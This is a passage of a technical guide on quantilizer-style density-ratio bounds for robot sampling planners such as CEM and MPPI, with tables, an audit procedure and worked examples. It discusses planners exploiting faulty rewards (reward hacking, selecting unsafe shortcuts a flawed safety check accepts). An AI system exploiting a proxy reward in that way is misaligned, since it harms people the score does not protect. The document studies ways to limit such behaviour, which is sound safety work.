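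In its experiments, this made a large difference for glucose and a small one for traffic. The table gives the median true reward (in thousands) over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Base policy | Chi-squared penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits to states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
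| Traffic control | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 |

### Kosoy's limit on state visits

For hidden costs that depend on the state, Kosoy's quantilal control replaces the density ratio of plans with a ratio of visits. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later time steps counting for less by a discount factor γ per step:

$$Z_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(\text{state at time } t \text{ is } s)$$

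Let σ be the base policy. If $Z_\pi(s)$ is never more than r times $Z_\sigma(s)$, the discounted hidden cost of π is at most r times the base policy's. The proof is the quantilizer's own, with states in place of plans. In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls in the state with the highest ratio, so the *quantilal policy* is the one that maximises

$$E_{Z_\pi}[\text{reward}] \;-\; k\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

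where k is the base policy's expected hidden cost.

One can also cap the ratio and look for the best score under that cap. This is the result for the cart with a cap of 10, using long-run shares of time, the limit of the discounted shares as γ approaches 1.

| | Base policy | Quantilizer at each step, q = 0.1 | Best policy with a visit ratio of at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the centre | 90.1% | 33.3% | 45.5% |
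| Time at the edge | 9.0% | 33.3% | 45.5% |
| Time on the cable | 0.9% | 33.3% | 9.0% |
| Highest visit ratio | 1 | 37 | 10 |
| Average score per step | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The best policy always drifts from the centre to the edge, and from there drifts onto the cable about one time in five. It has to be random because a deterministic policy that respects the ceiling can never go onto the cable, which limits its average score to 0.50.

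The search must be restricted to policies� achievable visit frequencies, meaning how often the cart can actually visit each state. Applying the quantilizer's formula directly to states would put the cart at the edge 90% of the time, but it can spend at most half its time there because it has to leave after every visit.

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, does this with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time:

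1. Introduce an unknown for every pair of state and action, equal to the discounted share of time in which the robot is in that state and takes that action.
2. Require the shares to be non-negative, to sum to one and to balance, so that the time spent in each state matches the flow into it from other states and from the start.
3. Set the shares to zero for states that the base policy never visits.
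4. Maximise a number V that, for every remaining state, is at most the expected reward minus k times that state's visit ratio.
5. In each state, choose each action in proportion to its share.

The program needs a finite list of states and actions, the exact probability of every transition, the base policy's visit shares and a constant discount factor. A sampling planner usually lacks the first three. The car model that Williams and colleagues used has seven state variables and two controls. Dividing each of these nine variables into 20 levels would give about 1.3 billion states and 500 billion unknowns.

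Unlike the quantilizer's bound for a single decision, this guarantee also depends on the model. A policy that respects a visit ratio of 10 in the simulator may exceed it on the real road if the cart slides further than predicted and reaches the edge more often. The limit also doesn't cover harm that lies in a pattern of actions unless the state records the pattern. One extra variable is enough for the motor, but for the share trades the state would have to include the whole file.

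In larger problems, one can estimate visit ratios from data. *Correlated Proxies* trains a second network to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's, and the network's output approximates the logarithm of the ratio. This requires many recorded runs of both policies. The estimate is also likely to be least accurate for states the base policy almost never visits, where a ratio bound matters most.

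Limiting visits can also rule out good behaviour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looks at small grid worlds, each with a safe starting policy, a policy that exploits the faulty reward and the policy the designer wants. It finds that in many cases no strength of visit penalty would rank the wanted policy first. Suppose the safe policy scores 0, the wanted policy scores 2 at a divergence of 2 and the exploit scores 5 at a divergence of 3. The penalty per unit of divergence must then be below 1 for the wanted policy to beat the safe one, and above 3 for it to beat the exploit.

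### Warm starts move the base

So far the base policy has stayed fixed while the state changed. In CEM and MPPI controllers, the base policy usually changes too, because the controller centres each new batch of samples on the unexecuted part of its last plan. This is a *warm start*, which Williams and colleagues describe as key to their controller's performance.

A warm start also helps keep a planner from switching sides between time steps, which a quantilizer with a fixed base could do. On the eight-plan cart, a quantilizer that draws again at every time step will sometimes steer −20° and sometimes +24°. Until the cart has moved far enough for the scores to change, its average angle is +2°, straight at the post. The chance that ten draws all choose the same side is 1 in 512. Human drivers don't switch like this because they remember which way they decided to go. A base distribution built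 from their driving should therefore depend on what the cart has just done as well as where it is.

A warm start provides this memory by replacing the base distribution with one centred on the planner's last choice. Suppose a perfect quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from a Gaussian centred on its last choice, and higher numbers always score better. It moves up by an average of 1.75 standard deviations per decision, so after ten decisions it is about 17.5 standard deviations from where it began, even though each draw was at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution for that decision.

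MPPI settles down when the score has a definite best plan, but it settles on that plan and not near the original base. Im, Lim and Lee (2026), in *ProxPI*, prove this for costs that are quadratic near the best plan and do not change between updates. With noise of standard deviation r, temperature λ and a cost that curves with strength h, each update leaves a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + r^2 h}$$

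of the distance to the best plan. Take a fraction of one half, a trusted steering angle of 0° and a proxy score that is highest at 40°. A planner that returns to the trusted centre every time aims for 20° at every step. With a warm start it aims for 20°, then 30°, then 35°, and after ten updates, a quarter of a second at 40 updates a second, it is within 0.04° of 40°. The starting point no longer matters.

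Each command goes through many such updates before the robot carries it out. If a plan covers 2.5 seconds and the controller updates it 40 times a second, a command enters at the end of the plan and moves one place closer to execution with each update, so the planner revises it 100 times. If the base moves fully with the plan, these revisions compound much as repeated rounds do within a single planning call.

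#### Fresh samples from the original base

In each batch, Williams and colleagues draw a few plans from noise around zero. These can move the planner away from a useless old plan, but only if they score better than plans near the old one. In the steering example, plans near 0° score worse than plans near 40°, so they get little weight.

The fresh samples also don't change the planner's target distribution. Williams and colleagues note that the extra samples don't bias the estimate if they have the proper importance weights. The target still depends on where the planner centres its base. To keep the original ceiling for each decision, the planner has to weight every sample by its likelihood under the original base, as an anchored quantilizer does.

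#### Pulling the plan back to a trusted policy

A planner can also return to a trusted policy's suggestion at every time step. Im and colleagues criticise this practice because it throws away the planner's corrections each time. If the policy suits the task badly, the planner stays close to a bad plan, and more samples don't help. Their example is a policy trained to walk at a given speed, which is little help to a four-legged robot that has to rear up on its hind legs.

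Their alternative keeps the warm start and adds a cost of w times the squared distance from the policy's suggestion. The plan then settles a fraction 2w/(h + 2w) of the way from the best-scoring plan to the suggestion. If h = 2 and w = 1, it settles halfway. In simulations and on real robots, this worked about as well as existing methods when the policy suited the task, and much better when the policy did not.

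Despite this criticism, forgetting earlier corrections is partly an advantage for safety. It keeps the base fixed, and a quantilizer is supposed to stay near a trusted policy even when the score strongly favours something else. The added cost gives no comparable limit. If the best plan is very far away, a plan halfway to it is also far away, and a model error can put the apparent best plan anywhere.

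### Feedback also corrects errors

Replanning less would not necessarily make a robot safer. The bound applies to the worst possible hidden cost, and replanning can raise that bound while reducing actual harm.

Suppose a plan takes the cart past a post with 10 cm to spare, and wheel slip adds a random sideways error of about 1 cm per step. If the cart follows the plan for 50 steps without replanning, its error grows to about 7 cm, and it has about an 8% chance of ending more than 10 cm off course on the post's side. If it replans at every step and corrects the last slip, the error stays near 1 cm and it almost never hits the post. Yet for q = 0.1, replanning raises the formal upper bound on the density ratio from 10 for a single choice to $10^{50}$ for 50 choices.

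Feedback works here because the cart can observe the slip and the score penalises hitting the post. Feedback does not prevent harm that the score omits. For example, if the score ignores damage to a cable and the best-scoring route crosses it, replanning steers the cart back towards the cable after a gust of wind blows it off that route.

Staying close to the previous plan can itself be dangerous. *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Ito, Honda and Wasa, 2026) studies MPPI on systems that become unstable without control, such as a pole balanced on a cart. The noise around the old plan determines both where the planner searches and how strongly it responds to the current state. With too little noise, the planner nearly repeats its old plan and the pole falls, even if it draws infinitely many samples.

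Consider an example system with one state variable, whose error grows by 20% per step without control. Each plan has a single step, so the next plan always starts from zero. With equal costs on squared error and squared control, the final-state cost that Ito and colleagues use, and λ = 1, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least 0.24 to stop the error from growing. At 0.1 the error still grows by 16% per step, and at 0.5 it shrinks by 27% per step.

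Ito and colleagues solve this by directly computing the part of the plan that stabilises the system and sampling only the rest. In simulations of a pole on a cart and of a four-legged robot, their planner stayed stable with little noise and few samples. A similar division would suit a quantilizer. If the base distribution is a trusted stabilising controller plus noise, the planner doesn't need to move far from that distribution just to keep the robot upright.

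Other work proves that MPPI can keep a system under control even though every replanning step adds new randomness. *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (2026) shows that, with high probability, the system stays within bounds and returns close to its target state within a finite time. For linear systems, *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) separates the planner's error into a part that shrinks as the number of samples grows and a part that disappears only as the temperature goes to zero. A low temperature is therefore better for control, but it weakens the limits on departure from the base distribution. These results cover only stability, so they don't rule out harm that the cost function omits.

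The benefit of frequent replanning also depends on whether the model can handle the situations it creates. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, test a network that predicts a car's own path, executes only the beginning and then predicts again. Training only on recordings doesn't expose a network to the results of its own small errors. Training on simulated drives that included those errors reduced collisions at high replanning rates by up to 27.0% on one dataset and 79.5% on another. A base distribution cloned from recordings may have the same weakness, and a ratio bound relative to it gives little protection once the planner has drifted into situations no demonstrator encountered.

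A robot can also replan only when it needs to. In *AdaReP*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove that the penalty for following an old plan can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because the system's dynamics amplify each model error. Their method replans when the difference between the robot's actual and predicted states exceeds a threshold. The threshold is lower where small errors have large effects, so a robot arm opening a door replanned more often near the hinge. In 50 trials on a real arm, the method needed over 80% fewer model queries than replanning at every step and succeeded about as often (36 times versus 34).

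Replanning less often also tightens the formal bound, because the exponent in $(1/q)^T$ is the number of selections, not the number of time steps. If a robot makes 20 selections in 100 steps and follows each plan in between, the bound for q = 0.1 falls from $10^{100}$ to $10^{20}$. That is still far too high to guarantee anything, so fewer selections help only if each one also stays much closer to the base distribution.

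## Setting up and auditing a planner that keeps the bound

The bound for a whole run is the product of the bounds on its individual selections. An engineer can also fix the total bound first, then calculate how strongly the robot may select each time.

For example, suppose a delivery robot covers about 10 metres of office corridor in 50 steps of 0.2 seconds. Its proxy score is the distance covered, minus penalties for touching anything on its map. Trailing cables, bags and half-open doors are not on the map.

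### The procedure

1. Choose the total. The base distribution does unscored harm in one run in a million and the company tolerates one in 1,000, so the robot may multiply the base's hidden cost by up to 1,000.
2. Fix the base. Here it is a model cloned from remote-controlled driving, which proposes a path for the next ten steps given the robot's position and its last few movements. Nobody retrains it or recentres it on the robot's own plans without starting again at step 1.
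3. Divide the total. Five segments of ten steps allow a factor of 3.98 each, since 3.98⁵ is about 1,000.
4. Draw 200 independent paths from the base, without discarding any and redrawing.
5. Score them and keep the best 51. Keeping 50 would give a factor of 4, and 4⁵ is 1,024, just over the limit.
6. Draw one of the 51 with a fresh random number and follow it for ten steps. Do not average.
7. Log the state, the version of the base, the random seed, the number of paths drawn and kept, and the chosen path. Then return to step 4.

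The N/k bound limits each path to at most 200/51, or about 3.92, times its probability under the base. Over five segments, the limit grows to (200/51)^5, or about 928.

Step 1 requires evidence about the base itself, so the cloned model has to do the test driving, not the people it imitates. To be 95% confident that it causes harm in at most one run in a million, the company needs about 3 million runs without harm, or about 8,300 hours of driving. With only 30,000 harmless runs, the company could claim only a limit of one in 10,000. The total would then fall to 10, and the robot would have to keep the top 63% of paths in each segment instead of the top quarter.

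### Dividing the budget

If m selections share a total factor of C equally, each may use a factor of $C^{1/m}$. The table shows the options for C = 1,000.

| Selections per run | Steps in each | Factor per selection | Share of paths kept | Gain in the run's average score | Sideways drift before the next selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.15 | 87% | 1.7 | 1 cm |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.5 | 2 cm |
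| 5 | 10 | 4.0 | 25% | 2.8 | 3 cm |
| 2 | 25 | 32 | 3% | 3.2 | 5 cm |
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.4 | 7 cm |

The gains are in standard deviations of the run's score under the base. They are calculated assuming that each step adds an independent Gaussian amount to the score and that the model predicts long segments as well as short ones. The drift is calculated for a random, uncorrected slip of 1 cm per step.

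Longer segments use the budget better, but the gains shrink. Going from one step to ten adds 1.1 standard deviations, and going from ten to fifty adds only 0.5. With fifty-step segments, the robot would also drive for ten seconds on one prediction in a corridor where people walk. Ten steps seems a sensible compromise for this robot.

A robot can still correct its course within a segment. If a fixed tracking controller keeps it on the chosen path, and the base runs use the same controller, the controller's part of the density ratio cancels, just as the world's part does. An emergency stop cancels in the same way if the base runs also include it. These reactions therefore don't count toward the bound's limit on how often the robot selects a path, but switching to a new path mid-segment because the old one now scores worse does.

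#### Spending unevenly

The five factors needn't be equal. A crowded doorway may justify strong selection, while an empty corridor gives little reason to select. The robot can choose each factor as it goes, provided it keeps track of the factors it has already used.

Suppose it draws N paths in each segment and keeps K, where K may depend on the scores. Let h be any non-negative hidden cost of the whole run. The K paths are some of N independent base draws, so weighting each choice by K/N can't bring the average of h above the base's average. Applying this segment by segment gives

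$$E_{\text{planner}}\!\left[\frac{K_1}{N_1}\cdots\frac{K_m}{N_m}\,h\right] \;\le\; E_{\text{base}}[h]$$

If the robot never lets the product of the fractions of paths it keeps fall below 1/1,000, its expected hidden cost is at most 1,000 times the base's. If it keeps 20 of 200 paths at a doorway, it uses a factor of 10, which leaves a factor of 100 for the other four segments, or 3.16 each if divided equally. Once it has used the full factor of 1,000, it has to copy the base until the run ends.

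### Reading an existing planner

Engineers rarely build a planner from scratch, and an auditor usually has to judge a CEM or MPPI controller that already works. The auditor should find the code that draws the candidates, discards any of them, selects or weights them, refits the distribution and returns the command.

| What the code does | Ceiling for that selection |
|---|---|
| Draws from a fixed base and returns a random one of the k best | N/k |
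| Returns a random plan by weight, with a cap on the final weights | N times the cap |
| Returns the best of N plans after one round | N |
| Keeps every plan below a cost threshold, with no minimum number | N |
| Discards some plans and redraws | the ceiling above, divided by the share accepted |
| Centres the samples on the previous plan | relative to the previous plan, not to the trusted base |
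| Refits a Gaussian without likelihood ratios | usually none |
| Returns an average of plans | none in general |
| Reuses one fixed set of samples | none |

If any of the last three rows applies, the planner doesn't have the quantilizer's guarantee, and the audit for that guarantee can stop. Logs of good behaviour can't restore it, though the planner may be safe for other reasons.

### Density ratios for Gaussian samplers

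If both the base and the planner's final sampling distribution are Gaussian and treat the numbers in a plan as independent, as most CEM planners do, the peak ratios of the separate numbers multiply. For number j, let σ_j be the base's standard deviation, s_j the planner's and d_j the distance between their means. The peak ratio for the whole plan is then

$$\prod_j \frac{\sigma_j}{s_j}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{d_j^2}{2(\sigma_j^2-s_j^2)}\right)$$

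As with a single number, the ceiling is finite only if the spread of every changed number has shrunk. If the numbers are correlated, the equivalent check is to subtract the planner's covariance matrix from the base's. If the difference has a negative eigenvalue, no finite ceiling exists.

A ten-step segment with two controls contains 20 numbers. If a refit narrowed each spread by 10% and moved each mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, the change would barely show on a plot, but each number would multiply the ceiling by 1.14, and all 20 together would multiply it by 13.9. Choosing at random from the best 51 of 200 plans drawn from this sampler would then have a ceiling of 13.9 × 3.92, or about 55, far above the segment's allowance of 3.98. An anchored planner avoids this by weighting its samples back to the base.

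### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

If the base has no usable density, as with a diffusion model, an auditor can train a classifier to tell the planner's plans from the base's. If it sees equal numbers of both and gives plan x a probability c(x) of coming from the planner, the estimated density ratio is

$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

A classifier output of 0.8 therefore means a ratio of 4. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) points out that unequal classes need a correction. With ten base plans for every planner plan, the auditor has to multiply the ratio by ten. As a quick check, the estimated ratio should average one over fresh plans from the base.

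Both sets of plans have to come from the same situations. If the planner's logs contain more doorways than the base's, the classifier will partly learn to recognise doorways. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe the general form of this error in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*. A classifier trained on histories and actions together estimates their joint ratio, which then has to be divided by the ratio of the histories. The simplest remedy is to draw one plan from the planner and one from the base at every logged state.

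Large ratios are hard to estimate. If the right output is 0.99 and the classifier gives 0.9999, its error is only 0.01, but the estimated ratio rises from 99 to 9,999. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that the error in the ratio can be arbitrarily large even when the classifier's error is kept below a very small limit. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that the method typically works when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats. At much larger divergences it is often severely inaccurate, and exponentially more samples improve the estimate only linearly. A planner that keeps to the delivery robot's budget has a KL divergence of at most 1.4 nats per segment and 6.9 nats for the run, well within the workable range.

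An alternative is the relative density ratio, 2g/(g + 1), where g is the ordinary ratio. According to *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025), direct estimates of it are generally robust to unequal samples and poor overlap. It can't exceed 2, which keeps it stable but makes large ratios hard to tell apart. Ratios of 4 and 10 become 1.6 and 1.82, which are easy to distinguish, but 100 and 1,000 become 1.98 and 1.998. It therefore suits a check on one segment better than a check on the whole run.

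#### A test that needs no calibration

The classifier's accuracy alone can expose a violation. Suppose the planner makes no set of plans more than r times as likely as the base does. With equal numbers of both, no classifier can then be right more than

$$1-\frac{1}{2r}$$

of the time. To see this for r = 4, let a be the fraction of planner plans that the classifier labels correctly. It must also mislabel at least a/4 of the base plans, so its accuracy is at most half of a + 1 − a/4, which can't exceed 87.5%. If a classifier gets 95% on plans it hasn't seen, the planner breaks a limit of 4, whatever the individual outputs are worth.

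A classifier can show that a planner breaks the bound, but it can't show that the planner keeps it, because a weak classifier may miss the difference and rare plans may not appear in the samples at all. If the planner raises the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a million, 100,000 samples from each source will probably contain no example of it, and the audit would miss a density ratio of 1,000. Chen and colleagues make the related point that outside the data a learned ratio is extrapolation rather than estimation, and they warn against treating a missing ratio as merely a noisy one. Clipping estimated ratios stabilizes them, but it can't create a bound where the base never produces the plan. Showing that a planner keeps the bound therefore requires examining how it draws its plans.

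### What the weights reveal

When a planner picks one of its N base draws by weight, the most useful number to log is the largest normalised weight, because N times the highest value it can take is the ceiling on the factor. The delivery robot draws 200 paths and has a factor of 3.98, so it could allow no weight above about 2%.

Engineers more often log the effective sample size, which can hide the problem. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) lists three versions: the exponential of the weights' entropy, one over the sum of squared weights, and one over the largest weight. Suppose one of 200 paths has 10% of the weight and the rest share the other 90% equally.

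| Measure | Effective number of paths | 200 divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the entropy | 162 | 1.2 |
| One over the sum of squares | 71 | 2.8 |
| One over the largest weight | 10 | 20 |

The three measures correspond to the KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence and the ratio bound. The first two suggest the planner is within its factor of 3.98, but the third shows that it isn't.

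An effective sample size that is normal in control can be a warning sign when auditing the bound. *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* reports a simulation with 500 samples in which the effective sample size averaged about 0.3% of the batch, or 1.5 plans, while the system remained stable. The paper describes values this low as normal for MPPI. At an effective size of 1.5, one plan has at least two thirds of the weight, so a planner that drew by these weights would have a ceiling of at least 333.

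High values can also be misleading, because all of these measures ignore where the samples lie. After several refits, the candidates may be nearly identical and have nearly equal costs, so the effective sample size is close to N even if every candidate is far from the base. The measures are informative about safety only if the weights include the correction back to the original base.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies sampling planners that exploit rewards learned from human preferences. It derives a temperature that MPPI can check from its own weights and a threshold for not searching at all. Because these results build on earlier guarantees for chi-squared regularisation, they offer a promising check on average damage from a faulty reward, but they do not replace a cap on the largest weight.

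### Harms that one can name in advance

If the engineers know that the robot must not touch vases, they can specify this as a constraint. Constrained versions of CEM rank plans on safety before reward, so avoiding a specified harm is a condition rather than one more term in the score.

In *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wen and Topcu search over policies for a simulated robot. When too few sampled policies meet the constraint, the method picks as elites those that come closest to meeting it; otherwise, it picks the feasible policies with the best objective. In four navigation tasks with 30-step runs, the search started from a policy that broke the constraint and always found one that met it. CPO, a gradient-based method for constrained problems, needed far more samples or settled on a policy that still broke the constraint.

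These results don't show that the search is safe while it runs. Even when it started from a feasible policy, the constrained CEM left the feasible region early on, though it recovered quickly. Its convergence proof applies only in the limit of many rounds and allows convergence to a local optimum. The constraints were also mild. In the task that required reaching the goal and avoiding a bad region, a policy passed if it did both in half of its runs.

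*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to plans. The robot must learn both how it moves and what counts as a violation. Four or five neural networks each predict where a plan would lead, and a classifier predicts whether each state breaks a rule. The planner scores a plan's reward by the average over the networks and its safety by the worst prediction among them. In each of up to about eight rounds, it draws 500 eight-step plans, keeps at most 12 elites and refits to them.

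They tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal among hazards and vases. They compare the task to a delivery robot's. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. The other two planners used the same learned models but subtracted a large penalty for violations from the reward.

| Task | Robust CEM | CEM with a penalty | Random shooting with a penalty |
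|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, harder course | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, easier course | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, harder course | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Robust CEM had 69% to 93% fewer violations than CEM with a penalty, and slightly lower reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method refits near a hazard. If only five of the 12 best plans are safe, ordinary CEM averages all 12 and moves its next batch towards the hazard, while robust CEM refits to the five safe ones.

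None of this limits harms that nobody has specified. Robust CEM returns the best plan after several refits, so it has no bound on the ratio of a plan's probability under the planner to its probability under the base distribution. Even if it could select exactly from the base in every round, keeping 12 of 500 plans for eight rounds would only cap that ratio at about 9 × 10¹².

In the published algorithm, if only one plan is feasible, that plan alone determines the next distribution. The planner in OmniSafe (2023) instead ranks all plans by cost whenever there are fewer feasible plans than elites. It therefore always keeps the full number of elites, but these may include plans predicted to break a rule. Its code also stores the worst-case cost in a variable called "mean_episode_costs", which an auditor could easily mistake for an average.

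#### Where each approach fails

A learned safety check adds its own weakness. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a system that picks the highest-reward output among those a safety model accepts. If the unsafe outputs it wrongly accepts tend to score higher than the safe ones, stronger selection for reward picks them more often.

Suppose one in 100 of the paths that the delivery robot's check accepts is an unsafe shortcut over a trailing cable, and that these shortcuts score best. If the robot follows the best of 200 accepted paths, it takes a shortcut 87% of the time. If it instead picks at random from the best 51 of the 200, it does so at most 4% of the time.

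The ratio bound has the opposite weakness. With a total ratio of 1,000, it gives no protection against a harm that the base causes in more than one run in 1,000. If the remote drivers clipped chair legs in 5% of their runs, the engineers need to add an explicit constraint against clipping them.

A safety constraint is easy to combine with the N/k bound, because the bound holds for any ranking. The robot can rank its 200 paths by predicted safety first and distance second, keep the top 51 and draw one at random. The constraint helps the robot avoid chair legs to the extent that the model can predict collisions with them, while the bound also limits the risk from hazards nobody thought of. If fewer than 51 paths pass the safety check, the robot can draw from those that do and use the smaller k when it updates its running risk total, or stop if the update would put that total over its limit.

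### What the bound costs

An engineer can estimate the loss before the robot drives. For each of a few hundred recorded situations, the engineer draws 200 paths from the base distribution, scores them, and compares the average score of the best 51 with the single best score.

Suppose scores are Gaussian and the base covers an average of 8 metres in 50 steps, with a standard deviation of half a metre. Five random draws from the top quarter raise the average to about 9.4 metres, whereas sending the best of 200 paths each time would raise it to 11.1. Keeping the bound therefore loses about 1.7 metres, or 15% of the distance, but lowers the ceiling on hidden cost from 200⁵, about 3 × 10¹¹, to under 1,000.

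Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the harm is. If scuffing a wall is as bad as losing 20 metres of progress, the bound is worthwhile only if it prevents a scuff in at least one run in 12. If the harm is an injury that the company rates as equal to 10 kilometres of lost driving, preventing one injury in 6,000 runs is enough. The engineer can't tell from the guarantee how often the best-scoring paths do harm, and has to judge that from the quality of the model and the score.

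The loss is much larger if useful paths are rare. Suppose only one path in 100 gets through a half-closed door. A path picked at random from the best 51 succeeds about 4% of the time, while the best of 200 succeeds 87%. These figures match those for the cable because the rule treats all rare, high-scoring paths alike. Keeping two paths at the door uses a factor of 100 and leaves a factor of 1.78 for each of the other four segments. Two such doors would use a factor of 10,000, which is more than the whole budget. It then makes more sense to record people driving through half-closed doors than to raise the budget.

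Long runs are another poor fit. A ten-minute run has 300 ten-step segments, and a total of 1,000 allows a factor of only 1.02 for each. The robot would keep 98% of its paths, which is close to imitation, so the company might as well run the base and save the computation. (If the harms of separate deliveries simply add up, each delivery can have its own budget.)

The bound is also not worth keeping if the score already covers nearly everything that matters. A robot arm that sorts plastic bottles behind a fence can do little unscored harm, and explicit constraints on force and speed probably prevent most of it. When ordinary actions can do great unscored good, Carey's results favour plain imitation or plain maximisation over anything in between. The bound is worth keeping mainly on short tasks where the base is well tested and often succeeds, and where a rare mistake would do far more harm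 than a slow delivery.
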